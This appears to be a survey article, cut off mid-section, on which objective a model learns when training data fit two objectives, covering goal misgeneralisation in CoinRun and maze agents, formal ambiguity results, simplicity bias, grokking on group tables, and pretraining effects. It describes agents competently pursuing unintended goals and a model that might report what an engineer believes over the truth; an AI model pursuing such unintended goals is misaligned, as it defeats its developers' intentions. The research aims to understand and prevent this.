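# Which of two objectives a model learns when its fine-tuning data fit both

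## What does it mean for two objectives to be indistinguishable in training?

Two objectives are indistinguishable in training when they call for the same actions in every situation that occurs there. The examples or rewards a model learns from then leave open which objective it should pursue. The model can perform perfectly in training while following either one, and the difference shows only later, in a situation where the two objectives call for different actions. Researchers' names for this problem include underspecification, meaning that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a model competently pursues an unintended objective in new situations because that objective also fitted the training data. The problem can arise in large language models as well as in small game-playing networks, and a much-studied example is the game CoinRun.

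### The CoinRun agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, to measure how well game-playing agents cope with new levels. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a single coin at the far right, past monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

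The reward was correct throughout training, and the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same moves on every training level, so an agent following either objective earned the same reward.

The number of coins the agent collected is a misleading measure of how completely it ignored them, because anything that runs to the right will hit some by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a blind policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent being better at surviving, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. They also promote their company's own remedy in the paper, but the comparison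 does not depend on it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with one for which the coin was invisible and found that theirs missed the coin less often, so the coin may have weakly attracted it.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the moved coin far more often, and larger shares increased this further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original failure, then found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level collected coins anywhere.

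The 2% figure does not hold for every task, though. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which they could set the share of levels that separate the intended goal from a rival. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game.

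CoinRun also shows that more than two objectives may fit the same training data. "Go to the end" could mean "move right" or "move to the end wall", and the training levels fit both. Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. Yet the network's critic, the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. A test can distinguish two objectives only if they predict different results in that test, and different parts of one network may fit different objectives.

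### Objectives, training methods and tests

An objective is a description of what a model's choices aim at, used to predict what the model will do. It does not assume that a separate component inside the network stores a goal. Shah and colleagues similarly call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. It is a separate question whether "go to the end" counts as an objective even in this sense, or is only a shortcut, meaning a surface cue or fixed response that gives the right actions in training without tracking what the objective is about.

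Two objectives are behaviourally equivalent on a set of training inputs if they prescribe the same actions on every input in the set. They may differ on other inputs. Data are ambiguous if they fit both objectives equally well.

The CoinRun agent learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and the algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely. In supervised training on demonstrations, the model instead receives inputs paired with the right responses, and the algorithm makes those responses more likely. Ambiguity can arise in both. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a supervised example. A model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude" fit the data equally well. The two objectives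 give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where one would want the model's help.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, by either method. It matters more than it used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including refining a model for specific tasks. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which began as an untrained network, a language model has already had extensive training when fine-tuning starts, and that training may favour one objective before the model is fine-tuned on any ambiguous examples.

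A disambiguating test is an input on which the two objectives require different actions, so the model's choice shows which one it follows. An input can be out of distribution, meaning unlike the training inputs, without being a disambiguating test. For example, a CoinRun level with an unfamiliar background and the coin at the end is out of distribution, but the agent's behavior on it doesn't show which objective the agent follows.

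When the data fit both objectives, whatever makes a model learn one rather than the other is called its inductive bias. One possible bias is a preference for simple solutions. Inductive bias can be hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar kind of network in similar mazes, with crosses, rings and other shapes in several colours, and found that shape tended to count for more than colour. Neither preference is the correct one, because a reward for reaching a yellow line equally rewards reaching lines and reaching yellow things.

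### A formal definition

Friedl and colleagues define this situation exactly and call it goal-environment ambiguity. Their definition uses three standard terms from decision theory. A utility function assigns a score to each outcome. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected score.

Let S be the set of distributions of situations that training can draw on, U the utility function that training rewards, and Ũ some other utility function. Write Opt(U, σ) for the set of policies that are optimal for U under a distribution σ. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

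Opt(U, σ) = Opt(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S.

In CoinRun, U rewards touching the coin, Ũ rewards reaching the right-hand end, and S contains only levels with the coin at that end. The equality no longer holds once the coin can be elsewhere.

Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent that is optimal for U on all of S. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ, and that on some distribution outside S, every policy that maximises Ũ does very badly by U. Then the method may output an agent that optimises Ũ on that distribution, and so does very badly by U, the objective its developers intended.

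The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its policies on S are also optimal for U. The agent therefore meets the training method's only condition, so the method may output it. Outside S, on the distribution where the two utilities diverge, the agent still optimises Ũ.

The lemma depends almost entirely on the premise that the training method may output *any* agent that behaves optimally in training. Real methods favour some of these agents over others, and the lemma does not give a probability for the bad outcome. It does show that a perfect score in training doesn't guarantee the intended objective, however long the training lasted. Finding out which of the permitted agents a real method produces requires experiments.

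The ambiguity does not have to be perfect, either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result for training that stops at a nearly optimal policy, as all practical training does. Scale the reward so that a policy's return on any level lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the proportion of levels that separate the intended goal from its rival. The two goals need not be equivalent on the other levels. It is enough that every policy that is best for the rival there is also best for the intended goal. A policy that pursues the rival goal everywhere then loses nothing on those levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so on average it falls short of the best return by at most α. If training can end with any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with this one.

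### Why more ambiguous data do not help

The 100,000 CoinRun levels were varied, and the variety taught the agent to handle many kinds of obstacle. On the question of coin or end they contained no evidence at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of data, makes the point in numbers. For two hypotheses A and B it reads:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

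Suppose a learner is choosing between two objectives, A and B, and starts with odds of 4 to 1 for A, a probability of 80%. Each training example multiplies those odds by the probability of the example under A divided by its probability under B. If both objectives predict the example equally well, that ratio is 1, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after ten thousand such examples.

Adding a single example to which A gave a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9 changes the odds to 4/1 × 0.1/0.9 = 4/9, or 9 to 4 in favour of B, whose probability rises from 20% to about 69%. A second such example makes the odds 81 to 4, and B's probability about 95%. As long as the data are ambiguous, only the starting odds determine which objective is favoured. For a neural network, the counterpart of those odds is its inductive bias together with the effects of earlier training on its weights.

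The analogy is useful but loose, first because networks are not exact Bayesian learners. The loss L, which training reduces, is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Training would then be Bayesian if it produced weights θ with a probability density proportional to ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the density before training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls this "likely false for real-world neural networks". Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the match for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the weights in small steps computed from small random batches of data. Across a range of architectures and datasets, the Bayesian probability of a solution was the main determinant of how often SGD reached it, though smaller differences remained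 that depended on the training setup. The Bayesian picture is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but too rough to rely on when two solutions have similar probabilities.

The maze experiments show a second gap between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. For a Bayesian learner, the *number* of separating examples matters, however many ambiguous ones surround them, but in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments the *share* mattered. The program generated new levels at every iteration, so the agent saw more and more separating levels, but below a certain share it still kept the wrong goal. Substantially longer training helped only slightly in the one game for which they report it. The likely reason, which also underlies their theorem, is that training optimises an average, and failing on one level in a hundred barely changes it.

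A third gap concerns the word "equally", because two objectives that lead to identical actions can still have different training losses. Suppose that a model following A gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.99 and a model following B gives it 0.9. If each model always takes its most probable action, both will choose the demonstrated one every time, but the loss on each example is about 0.01 for A and 0.105 for B. In Bayesian terms, each example multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, so ten thousand examples multiply them by a number with more than four hundred digits, even though the two models' actions never differ. With language models, the loss usually covers every word of a demonstrated response, which leaves even more room for such differences. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where the formal definition compares only optimal policies. Two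 utilities with the same optimal policy can still differ in how they rank the suboptimal policies that the agent follows while learning.

### The three-part experiment

Neither the data nor the theory settles which objective a model will learn, so researchers have to train models and test them. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) uses the basic design. It fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes, with labels that fitted both a linguistic rule and a surface feature of the sentences. It then tested the model on sentences for which only the linguistic rule gave the right label. In a variation, it mixed small numbers of such sentences into the training set to measure how much evidence it takes to overturn the model's bias.

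With an earlier stage in front, the design has three parts:

1. *Prior exposure* (optional). Before the ambiguous stage, the model either reads texts that describe one of the objectives or practises pursuing it. A comparison model skips this stage or gets the other objective.
2. *Ambiguous training.* All models train on the same data, which fit both objectives.
3. *Disambiguating test.* The models face inputs on which A and B prescribe different actions, and the experimenter records what they choose.

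If models that differ only in their earlier training end up behaving differently, the outcome is path-dependent, meaning it depends on the order and content of that earlier training as well as on the final dataset.

Brown and Young's study is a recent example of the full scheme. Their agents trained in one or two stages of 3 million steps, each with a single target such as a red cross. A reward for reaching a red cross fits both the objective of reaching red things and the objective of reaching crosses. To test the agents, the researchers formed all 276 pairs from 24 objects, ran 100 episodes with each pair, and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Training did not require an agent's choices to be consistent across pairs, but a model that gave each object a single score for each agent correctly predicted the agent's more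 frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Such a test has more than two possible results:

- *A* or *B*. The model follows one objective consistently, as the CoinRun agent very nearly did.
- *A mixture.* The model's behaviour lies between the two. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields as protection, in episodes so short that monsters were almost always about. In longer episodes, once the monsters were gone, it went on collecting shields that had become useless. It still ate apples too, and so sat between "shields always first" and "shields only against monsters".
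- *A context-dependent switch.* The model follows A on some kinds of input and B on others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a fixed maze and found that some agents reached it in certain positions and missed it in the rest, though a few of those positions may simply lie on the way to the corner.
- *Neither.* The model follows some third objective that also fitted the data, or its behaviour falls apart.

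An average can hide different behaviors. A result of 50% for A could come from a model that follows A about half the time on every input, or from one that consistently follows A on one kind of input and B on another. It could also come from averaging ten training runs, five of which ended in A and five in B, because the outcome depends partly on chance, such as the network's random initial weights. Distinguishing these cases requires separate results for each input and each run.

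If a model fails to follow A in a test, that is also weak evidence that it learned B if it was unable to follow A there. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of a three-dimensional world upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and pursued no recognisable goal. They therefore count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new situation.

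## Does an untrained network pick the simpler objective?

When a network starts from random weights and two objectives fit its data equally well, only its architecture, starting weights, training algorithm and the details of the data can determine which one it learns. A common answer is that it learns the simpler one, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Experiments have found strong cases of this bias, but they have also found that the easier objective for one network may be harder for another, which makes it difficult to predict what a given network will learn. Most of these experiments train classifiers, which learn a rule for labeling inputs rather than for acting in an environment, but their training data are ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun's.

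### Two multiplication tables that overlap

One experiment uses two rules from algebra. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. It must also meet a few conditions; for example, every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, in which 9 + 5 = 2. A group's multiplication table has a row and a column for each element, and each cell holds the result of combining its row's element with its column's.

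Two different groups can agree on a large part of their tables. For example, let each element be a pair (r, k), where r is 0, 1 or 2 and k is a switch set to 0 or 1. In both groups the switches add, with 1 and 1 making 0. In the first group the r values also add, wrapping around to 0 after 2. In the second group they add if the first element's switch is 0 and subtract if it is 1. The product of (1, 1) and (1, 0) is therefore (2, 1) in the first group and (0, 1) in the second. The tables agree on the 18 cells where the first element's switch is 0, and on 6 more where the second element's r is 0, because adding 0 and subtracting 0 give the same result. Someone who saw only those 24 of the 36 cells could not tell which group they came from.

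The researchers built larger pairs in the same way. The group S5 consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the product of two rearrangements is the result of doing one after the other. A5 contains the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. A5×Z/2Z pairs each of those 60 with either setting of a two-way switch, so it also has 120 elements. With matching labels, the tables of S5 and A5×Z/2Z agree on 7,920 of 14,400 cells, or 55%. The networks trained only on those cells. Each had one hidden layer, took two elements as input and had to output their product.

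Networks of this kind can work out the full table of a single group from a random 40% of its cells. They do this by grokking, in which a network first memorises the training cells perfectly but has poor accuracy on the rest, and much later becomes nearly perfect on those too. A network trained on the overlap of two tables could grok either complete table.

### Most networks completed neither table

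The researchers trained 100 networks on the overlap of S5 and A5×Z/2Z. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. About 90% completed neither table, about 4% completed S5 and about 6% completed A5×Z/2Z. The researchers note that the difference between four networks and six is too small to show a preference. The networks could generalise to some extent, since they always filled in the rest of the overlap correctly when trained on a random 60% of it.

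The result was clearer for a second overlapping pair, S4 (the 24 rearrangements of four objects) and A4×Z/2Z. This time the researchers trained 10,000 networks. Again 93% completed neither table, but 6.5% completed S4 and only 0.5% completed A4×Z/2Z, a ratio of 13 to 1.

S4 is not obviously the simpler of the two, because the losing table, A4×Z/2Z, has the shorter description on paper. In A4×Z/2Z the two parts of an element combine separately, while in S4 the switch changes how the rest combines, like the subtraction in the small example. In a third pair, the table in which the parts combine separately did win. That pair set Z/48Z×Z/2Z, a 48-hour clock with a switch, against a variant in which the switch alters the clock arithmetic. The first group is commutative, meaning the order of the two elements makes no difference, and the second is not. The tables agreed on 75% of cells, and the commutative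 one was the only one any network completed. In a fourth pair, both groups were commutative and no network completed either table. The researchers suspect this was because the training set had an uneven mix of answers.

They also looked for a formula that would rank groups by complexity without training anything. One candidate used a group's irreducible representations, the basic ways of writing its elements as matrices. The formula raises the size of each representation's matrices to some power s greater than 2 and adds up the results. Among groups with the same number of elements, commutative ones get the lowest total because they need only 1×1 matrices, and this fits the third pair. But the representations of S4 have sizes 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, while A4×Z/2Z has six of size 1 and two of size 3. The total for S4 is therefore higher by 2^s − 4, which is positive for every s above 2, so the formula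 ranks A4×Z/2Z as simpler even though its table lost 13 to 1.

### Measuring the simplicity of a learnt solution

Another approach is to measure the trained network instead of the group. The researchers tried two measures, both from attempts to explain grokking.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that grokking happens when a task has both a memorising solution and a generalising one, and the generalising one is slower to learn but more efficient. A more efficient solution produces larger output scores, and so more confident answers, with the same weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Training often includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours a solution that works with smaller ones.

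The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how much a solution's weights can vary without raising its loss much. Near the solution, the weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most ε form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. If a network had one weight w and its loss were w², the region would have a width of 2ε^(1/2), so λ would be 1/2. If the loss were w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, the width would be 2ε^(1/4) and λ would be 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the first region 100-fold and the second only 10-fold. A low LLC means that many neighbouring settings do almost as well as the solution.

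The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models such as neural networks. In that theory, a Bayesian learner with n training examples favours the region of solutions with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss of the best solution in the region. If two regions A and B have the same loss, the odds in favour of A are about n^(λ_B − λ_A), leaving aside factors that grow more slowly. With LLCs of 10 and 12, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 after 100 examples and a million to 1 after 1,000.

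In the earlier Bayesian calculation, ambiguous data never changed the odds because each objective was treated as one hypothesis with fixed predictions. But a network can follow an objective with many different weight settings, most of them slightly inaccurate. More data rule out the inaccurate settings, and they rule out a larger share of all settings where the LLC is high. In theory, then, ambiguous data can favour the solution with the lower LLC, even though they fit both objectives. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the same theory to describe grokking as a shift between two regions that both have almost no training loss.

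Across the 10,000 networks, both measures partly predicted which table a network completed. Networks that completed S4 tended to have a lower weight norm, a lower LLC and a lower final training loss. Those that completed A4×Z/2Z tended to have a higher LLC and loss, though both were still typically lower than in networks that completed neither. But many networks that completed neither table also had a low LLC and a low loss. They may have found a third solution that is also simple.

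Final training loss correlated moderately with weight norm and very closely with the LLC, so the researchers could not tell whether networks learned a solution because it had a low LLC, because it used their weights efficiently, or because of some other property that correlates with both. They had no good explanation for the close correlation with the LLC, and they suspect it is specific to small networks trained on groups. They also took the measurements after training had finished, so the results do not show whether either measure can predict which solution a network will learn.

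### When the choice becomes fixed

Every training step in this experiment used the whole training set, so training involved no randomness and the starting weights completely determined the outcome. A tiny disturbance during training might still have reversed that outcome. To test when it became robust, the researchers saved the weights at regular intervals, added a little random noise to each saved copy and continued training from there.

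The noise could change the result only early in training, and it lost this effect well before the network's answers on the unseen cells showed which table it would complete. One network that ended with S5 moved briefly towards A5×Z/2Z after about 600 passes through the data, and it became more sensitive to noise again around then. Networks that completed a table stopped changing their answers, but many of the others kept changing theirs on the unseen cells late in training, while their answers on the training cells stayed perfect. The researchers kept the size of the training steps constant, and they think these late changes would probably have been less apparent if the steps had shrunk over time.

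A network can lose a table it has already completed. The researchers first trained networks on random cells from the whole S5 table until they had completed it, then continued training on the ambiguous overlap alone. About 7% of the networks lost part of the S5 table while still answering every cell of the overlap correctly, and a few of those later recovered it. When the starting table was A5×Z/2Z, 8% lost part of it.

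### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Stronger evidence for simplicity bias comes from datasets in which one feature is clearly easier to use than the others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs only one piece if all positive examples have high values of the feature and all negative examples have low values, but it needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

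One of the paper's datasets had 50 features, any of which was enough to classify every example. One feature needed a decision boundary with a single linear piece, and the other 49 needed four pieces. Shuffling a feature's values among the examples breaks its connection with the labels, which shows whether a network relies on it. When the simple feature was shuffled, the network's accuracy fell to chance, but it barely changed when the other 49 were shuffled. Another dataset used images of a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. The networks' predictions depended only on the digit.

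The bias was strong enough to reduce accuracy. In another dataset, they added noise to the simple feature so that it could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while the banded features still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature even though the data unambiguously favoured the complex ones. However, the result depends on artificial datasets with clearly separate features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work had no general definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with a single hidden layer.

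Gradient starvation is one explanation for such a bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect when one feature is learned faster than the others. With the usual classification loss, an example changes the network's output score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for the right label. In a two-class problem, p starts at about 0.5. Once the fast feature has raised p to 0.99, the example's influence has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01, which leaves the slower features a fiftieth of the original signal to learn from.

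*Gradient Starvation* illustrates this with a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly, the horizontal coordinate alone is enough, and the network does not use the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and a different architecture do not change this.

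Gradient starvation and circuit efficiency involve different kinds of simplicity. Starvation favours the solution that a network learns fastest, while weight decay favours the one that needs the smallest weights, however long it takes to learn. These solutions differ in grokking, where the network learns a memorising solution first and later replaces it with the efficient one. The length of training and the strength of weight decay may therefore affect which objective a network ends up with, so a claim that the simpler objective wins should specify the kind of simplicity.

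### Simpler for which network?

Simplicity also depends on the network's design. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. The test strings, such as "())(", satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

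All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they differed widely on the test. Of the 66 that followed the counting rule perfectly, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. Most two-layer networks came close to the nesting rule. Weight decay made networks with one or three layers more likely to count, and networks with two layers more likely to follow the nesting rule. If it favoured the simpler rule, it should have favoured the same rule every time. Li and colleagues conclude that no single rule is the simplest in every setting.

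Twelve one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed neither objective on the test strings. They answered "valid" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. They did not use this rule on the training strings, where it would have given the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks had learnt to suppress it only on strings like the training ones.

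Small changes in the training examples can also reverse a preference. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained networks on a single example, using 100 random seeds per setting. In one task, the input was a row of identical symbols and the output was a row twice as long. A network shown 10 symbols becoming 20 could learn to double the length or to add 10. With that example, 95% of recurrent networks of one type (which read their input one symbol at a time) learnt to add. When the example was 20 symbols becoming 40, 94% of networks of that type learnt to double, and none learnt to add. Transformers gave the memorised output whatever the input.

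Training data that doesn't bear on the ambiguous task can still affect which rule a network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary gives correct English. Some networks also had to copy statements unchanged. When these statements included clauses in the middle of the sentence, like "who doesn't sing", most networks learnt to move the main auxiliary. Without such statements, none of the 50 networks did, although the questions were equally ambiguous in both cases.

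### The role of the random seed

A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, usually the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reports that, in a similar question task, recurrent networks of one design that differed only in their seeds got the first word right in anywhere from 17% to 90% of test questions. Li and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the data separately and found similar effects. In the most extreme cases, changing either one shifted a network's test accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

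The seed matters most when other influences are balanced. When Qin and colleagues mixed statements that favoured one rule with statements that favoured the other, more runs became unstable. Their test accuracy rose and fell throughout training, while their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended with test accuracy close to 0% or 100%, so an average over seeds would not describe any of them.

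### Predicting the choice before training

A useful measure of simplicity would predict which objective a network will learn before it is trained. The best candidate so far is how easily each feature can be recovered from the untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave untrained image networks pictures of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture, then tested how well a linear classifier could recover each feature from the networks' internal activity. The classifier recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. After training on images in which two features predicted the label equally well, the networks represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture.

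In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of ones and zeros with an easy feature and a hard one. The hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time, but the trained network relied more on the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time. The easy feature was again easier to recover from the untrained network.

The ranking holds for particular networks and images and does not settle whether colour is simpler than shape in general. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, tended to follow shape. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports other influences, including the order in which a network learns features and their position in the input. The image experiment also measured what the networks represented, not which label they chose when colour and shape conflicted.

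Kharitonov and Chaabouni propose a more general measure, description length. It is the amount of information needed to send someone a rule's answers when both sides have the same learner and update it as the answers arrive. The better the learner predicts the next answer, the less information the sender has to add. Their transformers needed about 5 units for a rule that picks out the middle symbol of a string and 35 for one that picks out the symbol at a fixed position. Convolutional networks, which process the input through small sliding windows, needed 203 for the middle-symbol rule and 0 for the fixed-position rule. Each type of network also tended to learn the rule with the shorter description. But the calculation starts by training the learner on the ambiguous data, and if the sender transmits all the new answers at once, it is equivalent to the disambiguating test, so it measures a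 preference precisely but doesn't predict it independently.

For some very simple networks, theory may make prediction possible. Cullen and colleagues derive exact formulas for the LLC of one type of network trained on clock arithmetic, so it doesn't have to be estimated from a trained model. Li and colleagues found a clue in their bracket networks that comes later but is more practical. In some of these networks, attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which symbols to use) tracked how deeply the brackets were nested in ordinary strings. Those networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test, even compared with others of the same depth and weight decay. Yet some of the networks followed the nesting rule more closely when the researchers flattened all the attention patterns, so the tracking pattern helped to predict the rule even where it didn't produce it.

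## How does pretraining tilt the choice?

Before fine-tuning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict words in a very large collection of text. Pretraining can favour one of the two objectives that fit the fine-tuning data, because it determines which features of a text the model already detects and which behaviours it can already produce. Nobody writes ordinary pretraining text for this purpose, although some experiments add documents meant to favour one objective. Researchers first studied the effect of pretraining in small language models that could learn either grammatical rules or surface cues. More recent work looks at chat models, where the choice is often between a narrow and a broad reading of the same examples.

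### Grammar or surface cue

*Learning Which Features Matter*, the experiment with RoBERTa and ambiguous sentence labels, measured how the preference between grammatical and surface features changes with the amount of pretraining. It paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, giving 20 tasks. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither property. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties. The test sentences also came from different templates, so a model could not succeed by recognising familiar sentence patterns.

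The researchers pretrained 12 models, three on each of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version of RoBERTa, which by their estimate had read about 30 billion words. After fine-tuning on fully ambiguous data, the researchers' 12 models mostly followed the surface cue. Only the public RoBERTa fairly consistently preferred grammar, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. The preference therefore changed somewhere between 1 billion and about 30 billion words.

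Adding a few separating examples to the training set revealed earlier, smaller shifts. The more text a model had read, the fewer such examples it needed before it went over to the grammatical rule:

| Words of pretraining | Share of separating examples at which grammar overtook the surface cue |
|---|---|
| 1 million | did not fully change over, even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
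| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already changing over at 0% |

In the Bayesian picture, pretraining changed the starting odds, so it took less evidence to overturn them. On a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalised titles, the public RoBERTa needed 10 separating examples in 10,000. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words each needed 100.

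In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, nearly all the models with less pretraining learned the grammatical features well. The exceptions were two features that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words handled poorly. So these models could detect a grammatical feature and still not use it when a surface cue was available, and learning to prefer grammatical features took far more text than learning to detect them.

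The size of the effect depended on the pair. Most models ignored sentence length even with fully ambiguous data, but they strongly favoured capitalisation over grammar. The amount of text may not explain the whole jump between the 1-billion-word and 30-billion-word models, because the public RoBERTa was also trained on other kinds of text, including news, and network size differed between training sets.

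### How easily a model can extract a feature

Pretraining may make some features easier for a model to use than others. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured this ease of use, which they call extractability, before fine-tuning. Starting from the pretrained model, they trained a classifier to detect one feature. They then calculated the feature's description length, the same kind of quantity that Kharitonov and Chaabouni used for rules. A feature that the classifier learns from few examples has a short description length and is highly extractable.

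Lovering and colleagues measured each feature while holding the other constant, without first training on the ambiguous data, so their measure can serve as a prediction. If s is the surface cue, t the intended feature and MDL the description length, the relative extractability of the intended feature is

MDL(s) / MDL(t).

A value above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract than the cue.

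They first tried this on a small network, without pretraining, that classified rows of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned it once 0.1% of the training examples showed the cue without the intended feature. In another test, the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, which has a description length about a thousand times that of the cue. The network kept relying on the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

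They then fine-tuned several pretrained language models on 20 pairs of grammatical features and surface cues, starting with 2,000 sentences in each case. For each pair, they looked for the smallest share of separating examples at which a model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. This share tended to be smaller when the grammatical feature was easier to extract relative to the cue. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. A value of −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the cue, the models used it even though the training data did not favor it over the cue.

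Lovering and colleagues point out that these correlations do not establish a cause. Establishing one would take an experiment that makes a feature more extractable and then checks whether the model uses it more. The results do show why it isn't enough to ask whether a model *can* learn a feature. For all 20 pairs, BERT and T5 learned the grammatical feature almost perfectly in isolation, but they could fail to use it when an easier cue was also present.

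The bias appears to be strongest when the data are most ambiguous. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes classifiers built on networks that had already learned an easy and a hard feature. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when each predicted the new label only weakly, but relied more on the easy one as both became more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that the preference for extractable features also appears in reinforcement learning.

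### The same pretrained model, fine-tuned 100 times

Pretraining does not always determine which objective a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small output layer added to BERT.

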